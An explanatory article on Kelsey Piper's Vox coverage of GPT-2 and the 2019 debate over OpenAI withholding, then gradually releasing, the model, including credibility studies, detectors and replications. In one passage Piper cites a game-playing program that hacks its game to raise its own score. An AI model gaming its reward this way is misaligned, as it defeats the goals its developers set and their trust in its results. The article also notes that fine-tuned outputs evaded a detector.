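# Kelsey Piper's Vox coverage of GPT-2 and OpenAI's decision to withhold it

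## What GPT-2 was and what Piper reported about it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. It can write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 and said in the same announcement that it would not publish the full version, for fear of misuse. The next day, Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai called the decision "unusual", pointing out that AI researchers are usually very open with their trained models (Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*). Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at the news site Vox, had seen the system at work that week. Her report, "An AI helped us write this article", includes a passage that GPT-2 wrote.

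### How GPT-2 worked

The method fits on one line. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's technical paper on the model, treat a text as a string of symbols and break its probability into a chain of predictions:

p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so each factor is the estimated probability of the next symbol given everything before it. The symbols are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next symbol in real text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to raise the probability of the symbol that actually came next.

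GPT-2 uses the same guesses to write. A person supplies a prompt, the opening text for the model to continue. The model gives every symbol in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then picks one of the most likely symbols at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, without looking anything up at any step. Each guess is based on at most 1,024 symbols, somewhat less than a thousand words.

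OpenAI's team trained GPT-2 on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They kept only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's score for approval by other users, which was an easy way to get human judgement about which pages were worth reading. Cleaning and removing duplicates reduced the 45 million links to slightly over 8 million documents, or 40GB of text. (MIT Technology Review reported that the system took in 45 million pages, which is the number of links before cleaning.) The team also excluded Wikipedia, because many language tests draw on it, and links made after December 2017, so the model had no text from the year before its announcement.

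OpenAI trained four models of different sizes, which the GPT-2 paper lists at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later added a note to its code repository saying that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the corrected figures as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion. The GPT-2 paper uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest model, which had more than ten times the parameters of OpenAI's earlier GPT, but people soon used it for all four.

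Researchers were interested less in the prose than in the range of tasks the model could attempt without being trained for them. Radford and colleagues argue that ordinary web pages contain many incidental examples of such tasks. One page in the training text quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and then gives the English, and a program can learn some French by learning to predict the English words. The team could then give the model a task by typing the right prompt. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. Without that hint, the summaries scored 6.4 points lower on the standard measure.

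GPT-2 was poor at most of these side skills. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues called its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" in practice.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

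On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released the technical paper, the smallest model and the code needed to generate text with it. That model had 124 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the full one. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without asking its developer.

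The reason, in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI listed four that it could imagine:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automated production of spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money

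People already did all four by hand, but OpenAI was worried about cost and scale. It considered GPT-2 alongside earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video and concluded that fake content was becoming cheaper to make. It had also found that fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, gave more control over the output. OpenAI gave the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given star rating and product category.

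OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It thought withholding the weights would keep that group small at first and give AI researchers time to discuss norms for what to publish, when and to whom. Researchers in biology and computer security had debated such norms for years, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to do the same. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

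Writing for OpenAI that November, Solaiman and colleagues describe the February publication as the first step of a "staged release", in which a developer publishes larger and larger versions of a model over time and studies the effects in between. But the February announcement included no such plan, only a promise of further discussion. OpenAI introduced the term in a May update, when it published the second size.

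### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from headlines about GPT-2, though people often attribute it to OpenAI, which did not use those words in explaining its decision. The blog post *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) recorded the Guardian's headline on 15 February as "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to a critical essay that Zeus News carried that month, and the Guardian told readers in a second piece to "brace for the robot apocalypse".

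The headlines are not wildly distorted, since OpenAI did withhold the model because it feared harm. But "too dangerous" is a firm judgment about the model, whereas OpenAI had offered a guess about misuse and acknowledged its doubts. By adding "say creators", the Guardian attributed that judgment to OpenAI.

The story spread so fast partly because OpenAI had shown reporters the model. Piper got a demonstration. VentureBeat generated text with the model and heard from Alec Radford, the paper's first author, that the output improved with more context in the prompt, including capital letters. One sample it printed, which reads like a customer's review of a phone, includes the advice that if your phone has a camera "you can use that phone for pictures". Bloomberg's Jeremy Kahn built his report around a machine-written news story and referred to it in his title, *This Article Is Fake News. But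 It’s Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019).

A few outside experts had read drafts of the announcement or the paper, but most researchers who wanted to test OpenAI's claims had only the smallest model and a page of samples, which OpenAI acknowledged choosing by hand. The best-known sample continues a prompt about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, reprinted the sample's opening to examine it. OpenAI estimated that the full model produced something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. The hand-picked samples were not enough to check that estimate.

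### Piper's article

Piper had joined Vox the previous October to write for Future Perfect, a new section funded by a Rockefeller Foundation grant. The section took much of its inspiration from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Piper had run Stanford's EA group as a student, and she said in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that she took the job "for EA reasons". She had also already written a long Vox explainer on why some researchers regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity, so she was not a neutral technology reporter when she covered GPT-2.

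Piper's article was online within hours of the announcement. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) had linked to it by 3:17 a.m. on 15 February. Piper began by writing, half-jokingly, that one of the coolest AI systems she had ever seen might also be the one to put her out of work. The extract that SwissCognitive republished then covers the demonstration, which took place "earlier this week", and what the OpenAI team had told her about test results.

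She picked out two tests. On Winograd schemas, she reported, the system had set a record, and on the Children's Book Test its performance was "near-human". OpenAI's figures bear out both statements:

| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 89.05% | 82.3% | 92% |

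A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous word that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for example, "it" could mean the trophy or the suitcase. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-2 set a record by answering about 193 of the test's 273 questions correctly, about 19 more than the previous best system, but it still scored more than twenty percentage points below people. Radford and colleagues warned that the test set is small. They also checked whether the training text contained the answers, and found only one question whose answer it revealed.

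The Children's Book Test removes a word from a passage in a children's book and offers ten candidates to fill the gap. "Near-human" is a fair description here, because the full model came within three points of human scores on both nouns and names. But the small model that OpenAI released had also beaten the previous records, with 87.65% on nouns and 83.4% on names, and the 774-million-parameter version did slightly better on nouns than the full one. Scores like these cannot explain why the full model seemed riskier than the one OpenAI published. When OpenAI compared the sizes in May, it said the largest model's advantage was how easily it produced coherent text.

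Elsewhere Piper's account is slightly generous to the model. She wrote that it was "beginning to show promise" at translation, but it did worse than a word list when translating English into French. From French into English, it scored 11.5 on a standard scale where the best comparable system scored 33.5. The team had tried to filter out foreign pages, so the model had seen almost no French, and they were surprised that it could translate at all. Piper also listed Amazon reviews among the things it could generate, in a passage about how it had learned without training for particular tasks. However, the review generator that OpenAI described was a version fine-tuned for that task. These are small slips of emphasis in a piece written quickly, and she attributed the records to OpenAI instead of vouching for them herself.

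The article then presents the demonstration promised in its title. Piper set it up as an experiment in which the system would get a single sentence to start from and an invitation to "write the rest of this article", and the machine's continuation followed. The passage was introduced as a sample of the model's output, and it cannot have been long, because the system stopped at a few hundred words. Piper resumes immediately afterwards, and she wrote the account of the demonstration, the explanation of the technology and the criticism of the output. The headline's "helped us write" describes the model's contribution only loosely.

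Piper was less impressed by GPT-2's writing than OpenAI was. OpenAI had said that its samples felt close to human quality and held together for a page or more. Piper called the prose "pretty rough", with the occasional non-sequitur, and noted that the articles became less coherent as they went on. She asked Sam Bowman, who works on language processing at New York University, and he told her by email that the model "does seem to drift off topic eventually". OpenAI thanks Bowman for comments on drafts of both its announcement and its paper, so he was not a complete outsider. That probably made him a better witness, because he had seen the work early and chose to tell a reporter where it failed. OpenAI had acknowledged similar faults, including repetition, sudden changes of subject and descriptions of fires burning under water.

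Piper wrote that she would not be surprised to see some of the output in a newspaper, but warned that "the quotes and statistics are all made up". The model writes by predicting likely next words. A news story usually has a quotation in its third or fourth paragraph, so the model supplies one there, whether or not anybody said it. The paper reports that the full model answered 4.1% of short factual questions exactly right. Among the answers it rated most probable was California as the largest American state by land area, when the correct answer is Alaska.

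Working like that would soon get a reporter fired, but it would hardly matter to someone who wanted misleading news articles, the first misuse on OpenAI's list.

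## The 2019 argument over withholding the model

People split roughly by profession over whether that danger justified withholding the model. Researchers in language processing mostly disliked OpenAI's decision, as Howard reported the day after the announcement. People in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, an account from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They were glad that somebody had begun to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

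There were two arguments for caution, which are easy to confuse. One was that GPT-2 itself could do harm. The other was that a lab should practise restraint before its models become dangerous, and someone who thinks GPT-2 is harmless can still accept that.

### Restraint before the danger arrives

Piper's own argument was about AI in general. She made it to Wiblin and Harris in the podcast interview of 27 February 2019, while discussing her earlier explainer on AI risk. She said developers already build systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Her examples were a game-playing program that hacks the game to give itself a high score, and a parole program whose predictions differ by race in violation of American law. She called the game results hilarious and the parole results troubling. She argued that more powerful systems built with the same techniques would fail in the same ways on a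 larger scale, so work on safety should start now.

Piper liked this argument because readers could accept it without believing in a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. She thought a hard takeoff quite likely, but did not want the case for safety work to depend on it. When Wiblin asked whether alarming coverage might encourage a race to build powerful AI, Piper answered that she tried to make the subject "as un-sexy as possible" and to stress that careless development would benefit nobody, including the developers.

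Piper's argument applies only partly to GPT-2. She was describing accidents, in which a system does something its makers never wanted, while OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, in which the system does what a spammer asks. Her argument gives a lab a reason to form careful habits while its systems are still weak, but it does not show that publishing this model would have hurt anyone.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and his policy colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell applied the same idea to GPT-2 in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* (2019), an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on the day of the announcement. Brundage acknowledged that labs had withheld models and code before, but said OpenAI was doing something new by withholding a model explicitly because of possible misuse and announcing the reason to start a debate. He hoped other labs would adopt the practice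 as a norm. Askell stressed honesty, saying that when a lab admits it is uncomfortable releasing a model and explains why, people can follow its reasoning even if they disagree.

Brundage also thought the usual division between short-term and long-term AI risks was "super overblown", and admitted he had helped spread it. He saw growing evidence that AI would advance gradually. If it did, the same labs and governments would face similar decisions at each stage, including what to publish, and deciding what to do with a weak model would be practice for deciding what to do with a strong one.

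Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, put this more bluntly in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to the open letter in the same magazine. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and wrote that researchers should not wait for something far worse before asking these questions. His reasoning was partly political. He wanted laws on how companies and governments use text generators, and he thought a flat refusal to publish would have more emotional force than a promise to publish once better laws existed. He would have accepted a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time.

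### The harm GPT-2 might do

The other argument holds only if the model itself is dangerous, and its defenders mostly based that claim on how much text the model could produce. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that half of what impressed him was the coherence of the samples, and the other half was that the model could write at "a superhuman rate and scale". He also pointed out that a trained system is easy to copy, which affects how a lab releases it.

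Jeremy Howard had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. He told The Verge, in a remark Zelikman quotes, that people now had the technology to fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". He was a little less pessimistic about filtering in his own blog post, where he suggested using the same models to detect the output.

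Zelikman described the most specific version of the threat, which was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Somebody had submitted masses of fake public comments supporting the US Federal Communications Commission's repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The comments were recognizable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same format. Paying people to write varied comments avoids this problem but is slow and expensive. A program like GPT-2 could write varied comments very cheaply, for any cause and in response to any article.

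The argument about astroturfing is better than the one about fake news. Piper and others had noticed that GPT-2's writing became incoherent over a few hundred words, but a fake comment is only a few sentences long.

### Whether GPT-2 was special

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the critical essay that Zeus News carried. He described GPT-2 as a "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent language model" that had somehow taken over the news. Lipton agreed that machine-written text could be dangerous, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained programs to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to think itself special. In a passage that a commenter copied into the MetaFilter discussion, he called the work a "science-as-usual step forward" that any of tens of equally strong labs might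 produce within a month or two. He asked what withholding the model could then achieve.

Howard agreed that the model contained no real algorithmic leap, but thought the researchers' indifference "misses the point entirely". Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He added that the hard part in the history of technology has usually been showing that a problem can be solved at all. A former developer of dialogue systems made a similar point in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), recalling a search through a model's output in late 2016 for one sentence that sounded plausible in context. Little more than two years later, GPT-2 had written a whole story about unicorns that read like a news article, with some lapses in the middle.

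Zelikman answered with test scores. Researchers often measure a language model by its perplexity, which comes from the probability the model gives to a real text of n words:

perplexity = p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from a long passage, the previous best score was 99 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. Zelikman put people's score at between 1 and 2. On a set of Wikipedia articles the improvement was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.48, although the previous best model had been trained specifically on that set and GPT-2 had not.

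The LAMBADA result makes "slightly more coherent" look like an understatement, but it doesn't answer Lipton's main question. Zelikman himself accepted that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. Anyone with money can buy those, so other labs will catch up sooner than if they needed a new idea. Howard's remark about showing what is possible raises another problem for OpenAI, because by his account it had already revealed the hardest part on 14 February.

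### The Photoshop comparison

Hugh Zhang, who wrote the open letter in The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because they kill people whatever they believe, but a doctored photograph fools only people who do not suspect it, so the best protection is to make the technique widely known. Stalin could have his enemies erased from historical photographs because few people then knew this was possible. Photoshop later gave similar powers to high-school students, and after thirty years, Zhang wrote, society had "emerged relatively unscathed" because everyone knew about it. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

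Zhang also thought the text was not yet good enough to misuse. GPT-2's unicorn story gives the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he suspected that the nonsensical prompt made other nonsense harder to notice. OpenAI's Alec Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong page of samples, which weakened his evidence. Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

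Zelikman replied that fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing. It only had to repeat roughly what the headline said. He also rejected the comparison with photographs. People use pictures mainly to back up something they have said or written, whereas language is how they tell each other nearly everything. He went through the ways in which people might adapt to a flood of fake text and disliked all of them:

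- Websites could verify every user, but at the time Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users, and forums such as Reddit depend on anonymity.
- People could rely on networks of those they already trust, which would turn echo chambers into a formal arrangement.
- Everyone could write at greater length, since GPT-2 was worse at long pieces, but few people want to write an essay whenever they comment, and a later model would probably manage essays too.

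Zelikman has the stronger argument. People who doubt a photograph can check it against a written report, but if they learn to doubt every stranger's comment, they lose most of their reason to read comments, including the honest ones. Zhang's argument also leaves unclear why public awareness should require releasing the weights, since reporters were already telling the public what GPT-2 could do. He answered that work built on open code reaches people who never read a research blog, and mentioned a website of computer-generated faces and a computer-generated portrait that had sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars.

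### Missing evidence and closed doors

Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that OpenAI had offered no evidence of the harm it warned about and was closing off a science that had grown through open publication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expanded on both complaints later in February. It objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers while publishing only a bulleted list of general risks, without "any semblance of a rigorous risk assessment", but it took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. Without the model, independent researchers could not study those risks or look for ways to reduce them.

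OpenAI had let reporters try GPT-2, which annoyed researchers a good deal. EFF wrote that because journalists had access and the public did not, it was "hard to say just how advanced or scary" the model was. It wished journalists had at least discussed the model with outside experts before the headlines appeared.

Clark had explained OpenAI's press strategy to 80,000 Hours by comparing GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not open their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had more or less done so. Reporters already felt that the harms of AI got too little coverage, and Clark wanted to test the hypothesis that talking to them about harms would lead to a better discussion.

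That explains why OpenAI spoke to reporters, but not why researchers had to go without the model. A reporter with a demonstration can judge the prose, but can hardly measure how many readers it fools or how well a filter catches it. Zelikman defended the decision, but also wanted OpenAI to give the model to some non-profit institutions, under contract and for specific research. EFF, which criticized the decision, asked for full access for academic researchers. Since the two recommended nearly the same remedy, this looks like the soundest of the objections.

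Both EFF and Zhang were more worried about the example OpenAI was setting. EFF noted that AI research already depended on a few organisations with enormous computing power, and that private companies had commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret. The expectation of openness was one of the few pressures against that secrecy. If a respected lab abandoned openness on grounds of safety, others might decide that secrecy was acceptable, and the field could become like "an arms race between corporate giants". Zhang added that open code lets researchers check extraordinary claims. He wrote that people would believe OpenAI without checking, but only because of the excellent work it had published openly before.

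Defenders replied that OpenAI had been candid about its reasons, which made this different from ordinary company secrecy. One of them, Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher whom Zelikman quotes, said he was sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2 and now could not. He still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

### What a delay could achieve

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it and waits for a fix before the details are made public. EFF called the analogy "fundamentally useless". No company can fix society's readiness to believe false text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF thought waiting would make matters worse, because powerful institutions would reproduce the work while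 everyone else remained unaware of the risks.

Howard was kinder to the comparison. Security researchers speak of a "zero-day" attack when somebody exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and he was not sure he wanted to promote a norm that zero-day threats were acceptable in AI. He also tried to estimate how much time OpenAI had bought. Its previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed eighty processors for the same month, in ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each:

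10 × $7.34 × 720 hours ≈ $53,000

He estimated the cost at $50,000, then doubled it to allow for trial and error. A more patient group could spend around $20,000 on eight processors and a machine to put them in, and wait ten months. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to copy the model, which would give everyone else some extra time.

A price of $100,000 is a serious obstacle for volunteers and small organisations trying to detect the model's output, but not for a government. Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign government expanding an existing disinformation campaign. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had by then recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that August that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He said models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting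 text that the same models had written.

Zelikman conceded much of this. He expected a copy to appear online within a few months and acknowledged that big companies and governments, which had the most to gain from such a model, could build their own. He saw the delay chiefly as a chance for lawmakers to act. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, provided OpenAI committed to a date. The two essays' recommendations differ less than their titles do. Howard set out both sides and wrote of the choice, "Frankly, I don't know."

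### What evidence would settle it

Four disagreements remained, and each depends on different evidence.

The obvious way to judge how harmful the model was is to look for misuse after people could get hold of it. Finding none would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Zelikman had predicted text that was "practically undetectable". Researchers could also test how often readers believe GPT-2's articles, how often software catches them, and whether using the model saves a propagandist any money, given how cheaply people already write this sort of material.

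The value of a delay depends partly on how soon others can copy the work. Lipton had predicted comparable work within a month or two, and Howard had thought it would take at least a couple of months. Even if a copy appeared early, the delay could still have been useful, depending on how good the copy was and who could use it. Its value would also depend on whether platforms, lawmakers and detection researchers used the time, since a longer delay would have been no better if they did nothing.

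Early restraint builds useful norms only if other labs also hold back models, and do so for the reasons OpenAI gave. There were some signs of this within months. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI reported that the AI company Hugging Face had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that the makers of GROVER, a similar system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had held back their larger versions. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that releasing GPT-2 in stages had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Labs can also use a safety precedent as an excuse for secrecy, as EFF feared. One test of a lab's motive is whether it lets outsiders study the model it withholds and explains what would change its mind. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews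 with researchers, conducted between 2019 and 2021, which can show whether their attitudes changed.

The charge of hype is the hardest to test because it is partly about the motives of OpenAI's staff, which can't be determined from headlines but might be clear from their internal discussions. The effects are easier to examine. Zelikman had titled one section of his essay "Legislation Needs Hype", and OpenAI did testify to Congress about synthetic media, including text, in the months after the announcement. If the attention led to sensible rules or better research, Clark's experiment with the press worked. But if people mainly remembered that a lab had raised the alarm over a model that turned out to be harmless, they would have been less likely to believe the next warning.

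## What the staged release showed

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. In the meantime, it released two intermediate sizes, and other groups built their own versions.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample texts from all four models, a simple detector |
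| August | 774 million | a first report on the effects, a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | a better detector, an updated report |

Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI meant to use what it learned from each model to decide about releasing the next. It published the sample texts in May to help people and programs learn to recognise GPT-2's writing. By August it had seen very little misuse and many useful applications, such as tools that complete computer code or correct grammar. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but warned that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change that.

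Other developers released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI still kept to what it called "our original staged release plan", which dated only from May, because it wanted to give researchers a complete test case. The last part of the delay therefore served more to demonstrate staged release than to protect against misuse.

Each release also let more people judge the model. In May, Piper wrote a Vox piece on GPT-2's poetry, headlined "A poetry-writing AI has just been unveiled. It's ... pretty good". She had called its prose "pretty rough" in February, but a sudden change of subject does less harm to a poem than to a news story. A writer at The Next Web who had mocked the breathless coverage in February was alarmed by the 774-million-parameter model in August, and thought it worked almost well enough to count as a general-purpose text generator.

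OpenAI gave four universities access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. Its standard contract allowed only agreed research and required partners to submit their papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. This arrangement was close to what both EFF and Zelikman had wanted, but it let OpenAI control who studied its models and what they could publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report, later recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing it.

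### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In their first surveys, they gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, had it write twenty continuations and showed people the few most readable ones. In one group, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

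Picking the best samples imitates a propagandist with an editor. It says less about a spammer who publishes everything the program writes, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without the picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out advertisements and other debris. Two hundred people per model, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then each read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10:

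| Model | Mean credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The smallest of the three models did significantly worse than the others. The gap of 0.19 between the two largest was too small to distinguish from chance. The full model's best stories did somewhat better, with 19 readers giving them full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

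The written comments are more worrying than the averages. Many readers noticed errors or missing sources but still rated a story as credible because it seemed plausible, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might have produced it. This supports Zelikman's reply to Zhang that fake news had never needed to be consistent. A later Brookings commentary made the same point and added that GPT-2 could greatly increase the volume of such noise.

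OpenAI used these results in a slightly odd way. In August it released the 774-million-parameter model, and in the same post said the first survey had made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November it said the small gap between the two largest models made it more inclined to publish the full one. That is reasonable as a comparison between the two models, since the smaller one was already public. But a developer who compares each model only with the last can take many small steps without ever asking whether the total change is acceptable. The second study also used only one story about one country, and it measured whether people found the text credible rather than whether it changed their minds.

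### Propaganda and detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism asked what an extremist group could do with the weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, and generated about fifty texts from each version. The output soon took on the vocabulary of its sources, and a sorting program could largely separate the four ideologies by topic. The imitation sometimes failed. One text from the white-supremacist version argued against Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in the training material had quoted such arguments to rebut them.

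The experiment showed that misuse was feasible, but not that anyone would attempt it. Extremists already have plenty of manifestos, but the Middlebury team was worried about quantity. A group that wants to flood the comments under a video needs many posts that roughly express its views, and the quality of each hardly matters.

The Middlebury team also ran its texts through the detector that came with GROVER. The detector had caught ordinary GPT-2 output reasonably well, but it missed most of the fine-tuned text. It almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, which the team found somewhat reassuring. If a detector flags even 2% of what a network of accounts posts, 200 posts will produce about four flags, enough for an investigator to look closer. But this works only if false alarms are much rarer than 2%, and the Middlebury sample was too small to establish that.

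OpenAI's own detector did much better on text from the unmodified model. OpenAI researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from web pages. The detector was right about 95% of the time on passages a few hundred words long, half of them human-written and half machine-written.

A platform would find that figure much less useful than it sounds. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine posts, but also flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones:

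9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%

Five out of six accusations would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten in eleven would be right. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other clues, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

The 95% accuracy was also measured under fairly favorable conditions. Detectors needed around 70 words to reach 90% accuracy, so the short fake comments that Zelikman feared would be harder to catch than articles. The method the program used to choose among likely words mattered too. A detector trained on text produced with one method could do no better than chance on text produced with another, though training on a suitable method largely fixed this.

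These tests partly support Vanya Cohen's complaint that withholding GPT-2 held back the best tool for detecting it. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size, and researchers could train one on samples of the full model's writing, which OpenAI had published in May. Cohen's complaint holds for fine-tuned versions, which fooled the Middlebury team's detector, because researchers needed the weights to study them.

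### The copies

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a full-size copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), posted on 6 June, he wrote that he would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google had supplied the expensive part, the computing power for training, for free through a research programme.

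A week later Leahy announced that he would keep the model to himself. Clark, Radford and another OpenAI researcher had talked with him for about an hour, which he appreciated, but they had not changed his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, persuaded him by arguing for practising restraint early, whatever the risk from GPT-2 itself.

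The copy also performed poorly. Leahy had let test material leak into his training text, which spoiled his first measurements, and OpenAI helped him correct them. On LAMBADA, where lower is better, Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives 109 for his model and 8.6 for OpenAI's. The copy scored worse than even the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had already published, though he thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one. Withholding it therefore protected the public from very little. His restraint better supports the other argument for caution, because an outsider who disagreed with OpenAI about GPT-2 had still accepted the norm.

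Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, succeeded in August. They adapted GROVER's code, built their own dataset from web pages linked on Reddit, and got scores similar to OpenAI's on most tests. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Howard's first estimate in February had been almost the same.

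They published the weights, arguing that since others could do the same work, releasing a copy would help people prepare defences. According to IFLScience, they thought a high-school student with some coding knowledge could manage something similar. Leahy's result suggests this was optimistic. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper closely, but small differences in the training set-up ruined his model.

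OpenAI knew of other copies that stayed private. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI and the groups replicating its work had trouble sharing information. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to contact OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers about technical details but could not reach them, and OpenAI complained that it mostly could not find out how far other replication efforts had got.

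### Reading the absence of misuse

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. These people seemed to know little about machine learning. Most of the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, so the warnings about misuse may have prompted some of the interest in it.

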